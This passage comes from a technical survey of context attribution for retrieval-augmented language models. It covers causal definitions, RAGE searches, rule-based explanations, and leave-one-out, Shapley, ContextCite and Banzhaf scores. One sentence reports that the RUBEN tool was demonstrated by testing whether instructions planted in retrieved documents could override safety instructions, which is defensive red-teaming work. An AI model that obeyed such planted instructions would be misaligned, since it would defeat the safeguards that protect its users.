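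The last step, which turns contributions into shares, causes trouble of its own. RAGonite uses the softmax function with a temperature t:

$$A_i = \frac{e^{c_i/t}}{\sum_k e^{c_k/t}}$$

Without the temperature, the shares were often nearly equal. Saha Roy and colleagues describe a case with six clusters in which the top one got 20% and the others about 16% each. They set t to 0.05 to make the top cluster stand out. With that setting, the same contributions give it about 94% and the others about 1% each.

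But softmax depends only on the differences between contributions. Suppose two clusters have contributions of 0.05 and 0. Removing either one barely changes the answer, yet their shares are 73% and 27%. Contributions of 0.95 and 0.90 give the same shares, even though removing either cluster changes the answer almost completely. And if the model can produce the answer without the retrieved text, so that both contributions are 0, each cluster gets 50%. A user who sees only the shares can't tell these cases apart, so an explanation should show the raw contributions as well.

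### How many repeats separate an effect from noise

A contribution of 0.05 may also be random variation in how the system picks tokens. If rerunning the full context gives answers with an average similarity of 0.95 to the original, even a useless cluster will seem to contribute 0.05. RAGonite averages over repeated runs with each cluster removed but doesn't rerun the full context for comparison. Saha Roy and colleagues also report regenerating up to ten answers per question. With up to ten clusters, that suggests they removed each one only once.

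In a more careful procedure, Rauba and colleagues generate k answers from the original prompt and k from the altered one. They compute the similarities among the answers to the original prompt, which show the normal variation. They also compute the similarities between those answers and the answers to the altered prompt. The test statistic is a distance between these two sets of similarities.

To find out whether the distance is larger than chance would produce, they pool all 2k answers, divide them at random into two groups of k, and compute the distance again. They repeat this B times. The p-value is

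$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random divisions with at least the observed distance}}{1 + B}$$

This reuses the answers they already have, so the shuffling needs no further runs of the model.

The distance is seldom zero, even when nothing important has changed. Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 a medical question and added an instruction to act in a certain role. Four medical roles gave distances between 0.20 and 0.25, none of them statistically significant, while the role of comedian gave a significant distance of 0.32. They also found that changes were harder to detect in longer prompts, which is a problem for RAG because retrieved text makes prompts longer.

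The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the effect. In the clearest case, the model always answers "sunny" with the passage and always "unknown" without it. With three runs of each, there are 20 ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three, and two of them separate the answers perfectly (the real division and its mirror image). The p-value is about 2/20, or 0.1, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level. With four runs of each, the p-value falls to 2/70, or about 0.03.

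Testing ten passages requires a stricter threshold for each, because every test is another chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by ten, giving 0.005. Five runs per condition are then slightly too few, with a p-value of 0.008, but six are enough, at 0.002.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more runs. Suppose the original answer appears in 90% of runs with the full context and in 70% without a certain passage. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an experimenter needs about 60 runs with the passage and 60 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When testing ten passages, the number rises to about 100 runs with the full context and 100 without each passage, or 1,100 runs in total to explain one answer.

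A statistically significant change isn't necessarily meaningful, either. Acharyya and Priebe (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, warn that rewording a question without changing its meaning can shift the answers enough for an ordinary test to detect a difference. They propose testing whether a shift is larger than the shift this kind of rewording causes. The placebo removals described earlier provide the same kind of baseline for passages.

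Scoring the original answer avoids most of this noise. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured the noise that remains by removing sentences from thousands of prompts and repeating each measurement five times. The five open models they ran themselves gave identical results each time. For GPT-4o, which they could reach only through OpenAI's service, the effects of removal correlated at 0.953 between runs and at 0.891 with results from about two months earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results across the five runs, but these correlated at only 0.925 with the earlier results, so the model behind the service had evidently changed. Experimenters using such services should therefore score the original and altered contexts at about the same time.

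### When a model reveals no probabilities

Many commercial services provide log-probabilities for only a few likely tokens, and Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they provide none. Regenerating the answer still works but takes many runs. Another option is to measure the effects in an open model, but this assumes that they hold for the closed one.

Chlenski and colleagues tested this idea on eleven models and 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage. For every prompt, they recorded the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the difference changed. They measured agreement between two models with r², the share of the variation in one model's results that the other's results account for.

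Two models can give the same answer but depend on different sentences. For a typical pair of models, r² was 0.718 for the answers but only 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. Random noise explains almost none of this gap, since correcting for it raises 0.451 only to 0.455. The r² for removing sentences was 0.404 between a model the researchers ran themselves and one they reached through a hosting service. For removing single words, r² was 0.168 across all pairs.

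Part of the r² of 0.451 doesn't reflect the content of the sentences. Chlenski and colleagues also removed the question, which pushes every model away from its answer. When they shuffled the effects among segments with the same role and position, for prompts on which the models had given the same pair of answers, r² was still 0.175. For passage sentences alone, which are closest to the RAG case, r² was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after.

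An open model is a better guide to which sentence most influences another model's answer when its own answer depends heavily on one sentence. Chlenski and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the most influential passage sentence supported the answer of Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model. In the top third, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Chance would give 29%, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question gave 63%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify these cases.

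The result is limited because Qwen answered "True" to most of the top-third questions, and the pattern was much weaker for "False" answers. All the closed models in the study also returned some probabilities, so applying the result to models that return none is a guess. An experimenter can test that guess fairly easily by having the closed model answer several times with and without the sentence that the open model depended on most.

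## From a changed answer to a cause

If removing a passage changes the answer, an experimenter can infer that the passage helped cause the answer. This inference is unusually safe because the experimenter controls everything the model reads. It is much riskier to conclude that a passage played no part because the answer stayed the same. In the duplicates case, that reasoning would rule out both passages, although the model almost certainly got "sunny" from at least one of them.

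### Why altering the context is an experiment

Suppose an engineer finds in a RAG system's logs that answers are correct more often when the prompt contains a Wikipedia passage. The passages may have helped, but the questions could also explain the pattern. If someone asks about a famous person, the search is more likely to find a Wikipedia passage, and the model is more likely to know the answer from training. The person's fame is a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect.

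The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes such observations from interventions, in which someone sets a variable by hand. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, describe this as deleting the equation that normally determines the variable and setting it to a constant. In a RAG system, that equation is the search step, which picks passages based on the question. An experimenter who chooses the passages replaces that step. *Causality, mediation and time* explains that, in a causal diagram, an intervention removes the arrow that points to the altered variable and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. The question still influences the answer, but it is the same in both runs, so it can't explain a difference between them.

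RAG experiments have an advantage over medical trials because a model can answer the same question with and without a passage, while nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug at the same time. If the model always picks the most likely token, two runs are enough to show what difference the passage made.

Removing or altering retrieved text shows only that a particular change to the text had a particular effect on one model's output, with everything else fixed. It doesn't reveal what happened inside the model. Finding out whether the passage's content, wording or position caused the effect takes further edits and reorderings.

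Keeping everything else fixed is also harder when a system searches several times. In agentic RAG, the model reads the results of one search before writing the next query, so changing an early passage can change everything it retrieves afterwards. As with written reasoning, the experimenter must either keep the later steps as they were or let the system redo them.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, show that finding the cause of a wrong answer can depend heavily on whether later steps are redone after a repair. They changed one fact in the documents retrieved at a known step, let the system finish, and tested several ways of finding the altered step when the final answer was wrong. Two of the methods repaired a single step by repeating its search on clean documents, then checked whether the answer became correct. One kept all the other results, while the other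 let the system redo the later steps. When the altered fact was in step two, the method that kept the other results found the step in 59% of 51 failures, compared with 14% for the method that redid the later steps.

Both methods tested step one first, which probably explains much of the gap. If step one is repaired needlessly, the system still redoes step two with clean documents and may well get the right answer, so the method wrongly identifies step one as faulty. Redoing the later steps better shows what would have happened without a passage, but it can be a poor way to find the faulty step.

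### Necessary and sufficient sources

A source is necessary for an answer if removing it from the full context changes the answer. It is sufficient if the model gives the answer from that source alone. In the sole-source case, passage A is both. Each duplicate is sufficient but not necessary, and each passage in the two-step question is necessary but not sufficient.

When the model already knows the answer, it says "Paris" whatever the prompt contains, so every passage counts as sufficient under this definition. Sufficiency is therefore informative only if the model doesn't give the same answer with an empty context.

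Both definitions also assume that the answer either changes or doesn't, which is too simple if the system picks tokens at random. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that researchers often confuse two of Pearl's questions: what answers the altered system tends to give (an intervention), and whether this particular answer would have been different, given the random choices that produced it (a counterfactual).

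Rerunning the model can only narrow down the answer to the counterfactual question. Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity as the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. If the original answer appears with probability p when the source is present and q when it is absent, and there is no confounding, this probability lies between

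$$\frac{\max(0,\ p-q)}{p} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\min(p,\ 1-q)}{p}$$

In the earlier example, where an answer appears in 90% of runs with a passage and 70% without it, the probability that a particular occurrence of the answer depended on the passage is between 22% and 33%. Even thousands of runs can't reduce this range to a single figure. The lower figure is exact if removing the passage never turns some other answer into the original one. In the sole-source case, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the range is 89% to 100%, so the lack of a single figure matters little when the effect is large.

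Ravfogel and colleagues get a single figure by modelling the randomness explicitly. They add a random number to the model's score for each candidate token, and the candidate with the highest total is chosen. They then work out which random numbers fit the original text and reuse them in the altered system. They altered the model itself, but the same procedure would work for an altered prompt. If there are only two possible answers, each one token long, it gives the lower figure, 22%. That figure depends partly on convention, because other ways of modelling the randomness fit the same probabilities but can give different counterfactuals.

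### When either source is enough

Lawyers call the test for necessity the "but for" test. An event passes if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives an example in which the test fails. An arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes a tree, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The forest would still have burned without the match, or without the lightning, so by this test neither caused the fire.

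The duplicates case has the same structure, since only removing both passages changes the answer. An experimenter who removes passages one at a time would conclude that the answer didn't come from the context.

Halpern and Pearl's original definition, from 2001, repairs the test by allowing the experimenter to change something else first. Some of its conditions only matter when the possible causes influence one another, which passages in a fixed prompt don't. Without those conditions, a source is a cause of the answer if there is some set T of other sources for which both of these hold:

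- with T removed, the model still gives the answer;
- with T and the source removed, it doesn't.

If T is empty, this is the ordinary "but for" test. For the duplicate passages A and B, T contains one of the two. After the experimenter removes B, the answer depends on A, so A is a cause. B is a cause by the same argument.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the size of T to say how much of a cause something is. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it, its degree of responsibility is

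$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

A source that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6. Each of two duplicate sources has a responsibility of 1/2, and each of three has 1/3.

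Halpern's 2015 version of the definition is stricter. The experimenter may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. Passage B was in the prompt, so the experimenter can't remove it while testing A, and neither passage is a cause by itself. The pair is the cause, because removing both passages changes the answer but removing only one doesn't. Halpern calls each passage in such a pair "part of a cause".

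| Case | Necessary sources | Causes, 2001 definition | Causes, 2015 definition | Responsibility of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole source | A | A | A | 1 and 0 |
| Duplicates | None | A, B | The pair A and B | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Two-step question | A, B | A, B | A, B | 1 and 1 |
| Already known | None | None | None | 0 and 0 |

The 2001 definition gives the same causes for the duplicates as for the two-step question, although one duplicate is enough to produce the answer while the two-step question needs both passages. The 2015 definition and the degree of responsibility both distinguish the two cases. Responsibility does not divide credit, however, since the scores of the two passages in the two-step question add up to 2. Dividing credit requires graded scores such as the Shapley value.

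Halpern says there is no convincing way to prove that one definition of causation is right, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. The 2015 version is probably more useful for correcting a false answer, because it identifies what has to be removed. If two retrieved passages contain the same false claim, deleting only one would not correct the answer. The 2001 version gives a more direct list for someone who wants to check every passage that could have produced the answer.

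Neither version shows which duplicate the model used. Halpern discusses a puzzle in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the analysis includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy look the same. To identify Suzy as the sole cause, it also needs to include whose rock hit the bottle.

In the same way, a model may have copied "sunny" from passage A and ignored passage B. An experiment that only adds and removes passages does not measure which one the model copied from, so the two look equally important. Finding out which one it used would require measurements inside the model.

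### RAGE: searching for the smallest change

An experimenter can try every combination of two passages, but ten passages have 1,024 subsets and can appear in 3,628,800 orders. Rorseth and colleagues designed RAGE to look for the smallest change to the passages that changes the answer, without trying every possibility.

RAGE can search for combinations of sources in two directions. The top-down search starts with the full context and looks for the smallest set of sources whose removal changes the answer. The bottom-up search starts with an empty context and looks for the smallest set that makes the model give the chosen answer. Both searches try single sources before pairs and pairs before sets of three. They stop when the answer changes or when they reach a limit on the number of runs. RAGE ignores capitalization and punctuation when it compares answers.

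Among sets of equal size, RAGE starts with the one whose sources have the highest total estimated relevance. The user can base this estimate on either the search model's relevance scores or the language model's attention to each source. A good estimate saves runs only among sets of the same size. If the smallest set that changes the answer has three of the ten passages, RAGE must first test all 10 single passages and all 45 pairs.

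The two search directions give different results when sources are redundant or when an answer needs more than one of them. For the duplicates, the top-down search returns both passages, which match the cause under Halpern's 2015 definition. The bottom-up search returns only one, so a user might mistake it for the only source of the answer. For the two-step question, the top-down search returns one passage and the bottom-up search returns both. A user who wants to understand an answer should therefore run both searches.

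To test the effect of order, RAGE looks for the smallest reordering that changes the answer. It measures the similarity between two orders with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reverse order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed orders. Ten passages form 45 pairs, and swapping two neighbours reverses only one pair, so tau is (44 − 1)/45, or about 0.96. RAGE sorts all possible orders by tau and tests the most similar ones first, so it begins with the nine swaps of neighbours.

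In the tennis example, one such swap changed the answer from Federer to Djokovic, so the original answer was about as sensitive to order as possible. In another example, a user asks who most recently won the US Open women's singles. The model correctly answers "Coco Gauff", the 2023 champion, when the document about 2023 comes last, but answers "Iga Swiatek", the 2022 champion, when that document is moved towards the middle. Removing the document would show that the answer depended on it, but not that the model could fail to use it in another position.

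The paper offers only demonstrations like these, with no quantitative test. It doesn't show how often RAGE finds a change before reaching its limit, or whether ordering the sets by estimated relevance saves any runs.

### Rules that hold for every combination

RAGE also gives users simple rules, such as the one that tied the document on match wins to every "Roger Federer" answer. This doesn't mean that the document always produces that answer, since some other document might override it. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, look for this more demanding kind of rule, in two forms:

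- A retention rule names a set of sources and guarantees an outcome for every combination that includes all of them.
- An omission rule names a set of sources and guarantees an outcome for every combination that includes none of them.

The user defines the outcome with a yes-or-no test. The test can be as simple as matching a name, or it can use another language model to judge the answer.

In one of the paper's examples, a medical chatbot with five retrieved documents plays down the benefits of pulmonary rehabilitation for Long COVID. The search finds that the answer contradicts the clinical evidence whenever the second and fourth documents are both present, and that neither document is enough by itself. This single minimal rule covers all eight combinations that include both, so the user doesn't have to read eight separate results.

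To find such rules, the program starts with the full context and works down through smaller sets. A retention rule for a set must also hold for every set that contains it, so if a set fails the test, none of its subsets can form a valid rule and the program can skip them. For instance, a failure with sources 1, 2 and 3 rules out seven smaller sets, including the empty one. If the full context fails, the search ends after a single run. In the worst case, every set passes and the program has to test them all.

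Rorseth and colleagues counted the runs needed with GPT-5 mini on 50 HotpotQA questions that each required two particular passages. With ten passages, finding all the retention rules for a correct answer took about 500 runs, and finding all the omission rules for a wrong one took about 250. Finding both kinds together took about 750, compared with 1,024 for an exhaustive search. The reduction is useful, but the number of runs still grows exponentially, and they treat ten sources as the practical limit.

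The retention search would have needed only 258 runs if the model had been right exactly when both passages were present. It took nearly twice as many because the model was often right without them, so more combinations passed the test and the program could skip fewer.

Larger contexts have too many subsets to test each one. Fifty documents, for example, have more than a quadrillion. The program instead starts with all the documents as one block, then splits the block and discards the parts that don't appear in any minimal rule. In a constructed example with 50 documents, it finds the two that jointly produce the outcome in at most 78 runs. This works well because so few documents matter. If many did, the program would discard little and soon have too many blocks to test.

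The next table shows what the RAGE searches and the rules would ideally report for the four small cases. The retention rules are for getting the original answer, and the omission rules are for losing it.

| Case | RAGE, top-down | RAGE, bottom-up | Minimal retention rules | Minimal omission rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole source | A | A | A | A |
| Duplicates | A and B together | A or B | A; B | A and B together |
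| Two-step question | A or B | A and B together | A and B together | A; B |
| Already known | None | None | Any context, even an empty one | None |

Rules have the advantage of listing every minimal set, whereas RAGE stops at the first it finds. But the two kinds of rule can only identify the already-known case if the program tests the model with an empty context. In the HotpotQA experiments, the program recorded "N/A" for the empty context without running the model. The already-known case then gives exactly the same rules as the duplicates, and a user would conclude that the answer came from the passages.

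Rorseth and colleagues also compared the rules with HotpotQA's labels, which mark the passages needed to answer each question. They used 50 questions with five passages each and three models: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The program found almost all the retention rules expected from the labels, along with many others. Almost all the omission rules it found were consistent with the labels, but it missed many that the labels would lead one to expect.

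Most of these mismatches don't seem to be errors in the rules. The models often guessed correctly when a needed passage was missing, although their instructions were to return "N/A". Some passages labelled as irrelevant also helped. For a question about whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, several supposedly irrelevant passages mention Beastie Boys songs from before 1996, the year The Shins formed. A rule that includes one of these passages counts as wrong under the labels, even though it correctly describes what the model did.

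In *RUBEN*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2026) turned the method into an interactive tool and demonstrated it by testing whether instructions planted in documents could override a system's safety instructions. They warn that randomness in the model or the judge can change the rules from one run to the next. In the HotpotQA comparison, taking a majority vote over up to ten answers barely changed how well the rules matched the labels.

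That test used only five passages, however, so a rule about two of them had to hold for eight combinations. With ten passages, it would have to hold for 256. If the model gives the expected answer 99% of the time for each combination, and each combination is tested once, the rule has a 92% chance of holding for all of them with five passages but only an 8% chance with ten. Repeating each test and taking a majority vote would solve most of this problem, but would require several times as many runs. Rorseth and colleagues suggest that future versions could instead accept rules that hold for most combinations.

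## Scoring each source

RAGE and the rule-finding programs return sets of sources, which become hard to read once a context has dozens of sentences. Most attribution methods instead give each source a single score, so that a user can sort the sources and read the top few. This loses a lot of information, because ten passages get only ten scores, while v has 1,024 values, one for each subset. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values condense v differently, and the four small cases show what each loses.

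### Leave-one-out scores

The leave-one-out score is the drop in v when the experimenter removes one source from the full context:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Here D is the set of all the sources, and D \ {i} is that set without source i. In the sole-source case, removing passage A lowers the probability of "sunny" from 0.9 to 0.1, so A scores 0.8. Removing B changes nothing, so B scores 0. In the two-step question, both passages score 0.8. Each duplicate scores 0 because the other copy is still in the prompt. Both passages in the already-known case also score 0. A score can be negative, which means that the source made the model less likely to give the answer.

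The method takes one run per source, plus one for the full context. It is simple enough that researchers still treat its scores as a standard worth approximating. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to estimate these scores for prompts in which every token is a source, where a separate run for each would take too much computation.

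The zeros for duplicates are a practical problem because real documents repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that a model had answered correctly from pages that gave the necessary fact more than once, for instance in a chart and in a sentence. Masking only the place that the benchmark lists as the source left 76% to 94% of the answers correct, depending on the model. Masking every copy found left only 20% to 53% correct. There were only 25 to 32 such questions per model, but the gap is large. If v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, most of the listed places would have a leave-one-out score of 0.

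An experimenter can also measure how much a source adds to an empty context, v({i}) − v(∅). Each duplicate then scores 0.8, but each passage in the two-step question scores 0 because neither is useful alone.

### Shapley values

The leave-one-out score measures a source's effect when all the others are present. The Shapley value also takes into account its effect in smaller contexts. Imagine adding the sources to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, and recording how much v changes when source i goes in. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

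$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here n is the number of sources and |S| is the number of sources in S. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the sources in S come before source i. The passages can keep their original positions in the prompt regardless of the joining order.

Two passages can be added in only two orders. If duplicate A goes in first, it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, a gain of 0.8. If it goes in second, it adds nothing, so its average gain is 0.4. In the two-step question, passage A adds nothing if it goes in first and 0.8 if it goes in second, so its average gain is also 0.4.

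The table gives the scores of A and B in each case.

| Case | Leave-one-out | Added to an empty context | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole source | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 |
| Duplicates | 0 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Two-step question | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| Already known | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The Shapley values are the same for the duplicates as for the two-step question, even though the answer survives deleting one duplicate but not deleting one of the passages the two-step question needs. Leave-one-out scores distinguish these cases, but they give both duplicates zero, so a user can't tell whether the answer came from both passages or from neither.

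*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a similar result for two AI models that always respond identically. Each has a Shapley value of one half, although removing either one would lose nothing. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which passages to cut from a prompt, identifies redundancy as a case where leave-one-out fails. A system that automatically cut every passage with a leave-one-out score of 0 would delete both duplicates and lose the answer.

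The simplest remedy is to report both scores, because together they distinguish all four cases. This requires no extra model runs when the experimenter computes exact Shapley values, since that already involves running the model on the full context and on every context with one source missing.

### What the Shapley axioms guarantee

The Shapley value is popular largely because it is the only score with all four of these properties, known as axioms:

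- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(D) − v(∅), the total effect of the context.
- Symmetry: two sources that make the same difference to every subset get the same score.
- Dummy: a source that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Additivity: if two value functions are added together, each source's scores under them add up too.

Covert and colleagues point out that leave-one-out scores satisfy all of these except efficiency. The scores add up to 0 for the duplicates and 1.6 for the two-step question, although the context raised the probability by 0.8 in both cases.

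Efficiency lets a user read each score as a share of the total. But efficiency and symmetry together give the duplicates the same scores as the two passages in the two-step question. In both cases the passages are interchangeable and the total is 0.8, so each must get 0.4. Any way of averaging that avoids this must give up efficiency or symmetry.

Additivity is easy to misunderstand. Nematov and colleagues write that the axioms generally fail in RAG, because documents interact and the log-probability is "non-additive". By this they mean that the value of two groups of documents together is not the sum of their separate values. But the axiom concerns sums of value functions. If u and w are two value functions for the same sources, then

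$$\phi_i(u + w) = \phi_i(u) + \phi_i(w)$$

This axiom and the other three follow from the Shapley formula, so they hold for any v, however strongly the documents interact.

Additivity is useful in RAG when v is a log-probability, because a passage's Shapley values for individual statements then add up to its value for the whole answer. The log-probability of an answer with two statements is the log-probability of the first plus that of the second, given the first. If a passage has a Shapley value of 2.0 for the first statement and 0.5 for the second, its value for the whole answer is therefore 2.5. Leave-one-out scores add up in the same way. Neither kind of score adds up like this if v is a probability or a logit, because v for the whole answer is then not the sum of v for the two statements.

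The property Nematov and colleagues have in mind is whether the value function v gives each source the same effect regardless of what else is in the prompt. If it does, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are identical, so there is no need to compute the Shapley values, which take more computation. If sources interact, the Shapley value still satisfies its axioms, but one number per source can't fully describe v.

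Whether sources interact can also depend on the scale of v. Suppose the probability of the answer is 0.1 with neither of two passages, 0.3 with either one, and 0.9 with both. On a probability scale, the first passage adds 0.2 and the second adds 0.6, which looks like joint dependence. On a log-probability scale, each passage adds 1.10 whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction. Scores computed on different scales are therefore not interchangeable, and reports should state which scale they use.

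### ContextCite, step by step

Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset of sources. A context of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ of them. In ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead fit a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts how the language model responds to each subset. The method works as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Flip a fair coin for each sentence and build a prompt from those that come up heads.
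3. Score the original answer under this prompt with teacher forcing, and convert its probability to a logit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new coin flips, for example until there are 32 results.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.
6. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

The formula is

$$\hat{g}(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j x_j$$

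where d is the number of sentences, xⱼ is 1 if sentence j is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, wⱼ is its weight and b is the intercept, the prediction for an empty context. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, chooses the weights and intercept that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(y_i - \hat{g}(x^{(i)})\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

where m is the number of runs, x⁽ⁱ⁾ records which sentences were present in run i, and yᵢ is the logit from that run. The first part measures how badly the formula fits the results. The second part is the penalty, which grows with the size of the weights, so a sentence keeps a weight only if it improves the fit enough to pay for it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01.

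In one example, Llama 3 8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. After 32 runs, the fit shows that two sentences are mainly responsible for the answer. The logits from random contexts fall into four groups, according to whether the context contains both sentences, only the first, only the second, or neither. Removing both sentences lowers the logit by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, so a linear formula suits this answer well.

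In another example, from HotpotQA, Llama 3 70B is asked which artist has worked with King Crimson and also released a solo album in 2011. It answers Steven Wilson and the album *Grace for Drowning*. The two sentences with the facts needed to answer the question score highest. The one with the album's release date scores 7.96, and the one that lists King Crimson among the bands he has worked with scores 5.17. A sentence about the album's Grammy nomination ranks fourth with 2.93, although it doesn't help to answer the question. On the logit scale, 2.93 multiplies the odds of the answer by about 19, which is a large effect unless the score is an estimation error.

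### Why 32 runs can be enough for 98 sentences

Without the penalty, infinitely many formulas with 98 weights and an intercept would fit the 32 results perfectly, and most would predict new results badly. The penalty favours formulas in which only a few sentences have nonzero weights, which is reasonable if each statement in an answer depends on only a few sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this on news summaries and on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search-engine questions answered from Wikipedia articles. Even in long contexts, often only a few sentences met their factor-of-two test of relevance. With few runs, a fit with the penalty also predicted results for new random contexts more accurately than an ordinary fit.

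The coin flips make the few important sentences easy to find. Over 32 runs, each sentence has one of about four billion possible patterns of presence and absence. If the logit is high in exactly the runs that include sentence 40, another sentence is very unlikely to have the same pattern by chance. The fit therefore only has to find the few patterns that match the results, which takes far less data than measuring 98 effects separately.

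In theory, the number of runs needed is proportional to k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total number of sentences. Going from 98 sentences to 980 raises log d from 4.6 to 6.9, so it takes about one and a half times as many runs. Doubling the number of sentences that matter doubles the runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite's predictions were less accurate when they used single words as sources. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do.

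### When a straight line doesn't fit

Sparsity helps only if a linear formula is roughly right, which it isn't for the duplicates. Suppose an experimenter runs all four contexts and fits the probability of "sunny" by ordinary least squares, with no penalty and no logit. The best fit is

$$\hat{v} = 0.3 + 0.4\,x_A + 0.4\,x_B$$

| Context | Actual probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
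| Neither passage | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The linear formula predicts an impossible probability of 1.1 for the full context because it gives the second passage the same effect as the first, although the second copy adds nothing. For the two-step question, the best fit has the same two weights but a different intercept, −0.1, so it predicts a negative probability for the empty context. A user who sees only the weights can't tell the two cases apart.

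ContextCite uses logits, which removes this warning sign. On the logit scale, the best fit for the duplicates has an intercept of −1.10 and a weight of 2.20 for each passage. Converted back to probabilities, its predictions are 0.25 with neither passage, 0.75 with either one alone, and 0.96 with both. These are all valid probabilities, but the predictions for neither passage and for either one alone are still off by 0.15.

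Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a linear formula to fail when many sources contain the same information, and Liaw and colleagues add that surrogate models are not guaranteed to be accurate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few random contexts out of the fit and comparing the formula's predictions for them with the actual results. This check takes only a few extra runs and is always worth doing, because the scores look equally plausible whether or not the formula fits.

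### Banzhaf values and Kernel SHAP

Suppose the experimenter drops the penalty and has enough runs. Because a fair coin decides whether each sentence is present, its weight then becomes the average result with the sentence minus the average result without it. For duplicate A, the average probability is 0.9 with it and 0.5 without it, which gives 0.4. Game theorists call this difference the Banzhaf value:

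$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Kernel Banzhaf* that an ordinary least-squares fit to all the subsets gives exactly the Banzhaf values. A fit to random subsets estimates them. ContextCite's penalty pulls its weights slightly towards zero, by about 0.04 on the logit scale if there are many runs, so its scores are nearly Banzhaf values of the logit.

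The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every subset, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size. With two sources the weights are the same, so the Banzhaf values for the four cases equal the Shapley values. With more sources they can differ greatly. Suppose the context contains ten copies of the same passage, and any one of them is enough to raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Each copy then has a Shapley value of 0.08, and the ten values add up to 0.8. Each has a Banzhaf value of only 0.0016, because a copy changes the probability only when the other nine are all absent.

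ContextCite samples subsets in the same way. A random context leaves out all ten copies only once in 1,024 runs on average, so there is a 97% chance that all 32 runs will include at least one copy. The probability would then be 0.9 in every run, and every copy would score 0. The more often the context repeats a fact, the more likely ContextCite is to miss that the answer depends on it.

The Banzhaf value has an advantage when an experimenter has to decide how finely to split the text. Covert and colleagues explain that if two sources are merged, the new source's Banzhaf value is the sum of the old ones. With three copies of a passage, for example, each copy has a Banzhaf value of 0.2, and merging two of them gives a source with a value of 0.4. Each copy's Shapley value is 0.27, or 0.53 for two, but the merged source's is only 0.4. Adding up the Shapley values of two sentences can therefore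 give a different result from scoring them as a single passage.

A linear fit can also produce Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, found that the fit only has to count some subsets more than others. Their method, Kernel SHAP, gives each subset the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

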